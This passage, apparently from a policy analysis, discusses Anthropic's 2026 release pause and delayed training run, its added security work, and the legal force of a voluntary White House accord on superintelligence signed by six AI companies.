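On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Neither this pause nor Musk's suggestion that companies withhold new capabilities from the public would by itself stop a company from using its models for research.

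Anthropic's delay to its next training run affects internal research more directly. The company postponed the start of pretraining from November to January and assigned more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Mathur reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

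Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The delay came 20 days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, but the policy didn't require a delay, so the timing doesn't show that meeting the threshold caused it. Anthropic also chose how long to wait, and could have started training in December, or not until March, without breaking any rule on when to train.

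### The legal force of the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

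The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that signed it and then let an unreleased model run its research without an audit would break its promise to the president, but it wouldn't break the law by doing so.

A company could make some of the same promises enforceable by putting them in the framework that California requires. Nobody could sue over the accord itself, but if Anthropic, now a public company, falsely told its shareholders that it was following the accord, they might be able to sue under securities law.
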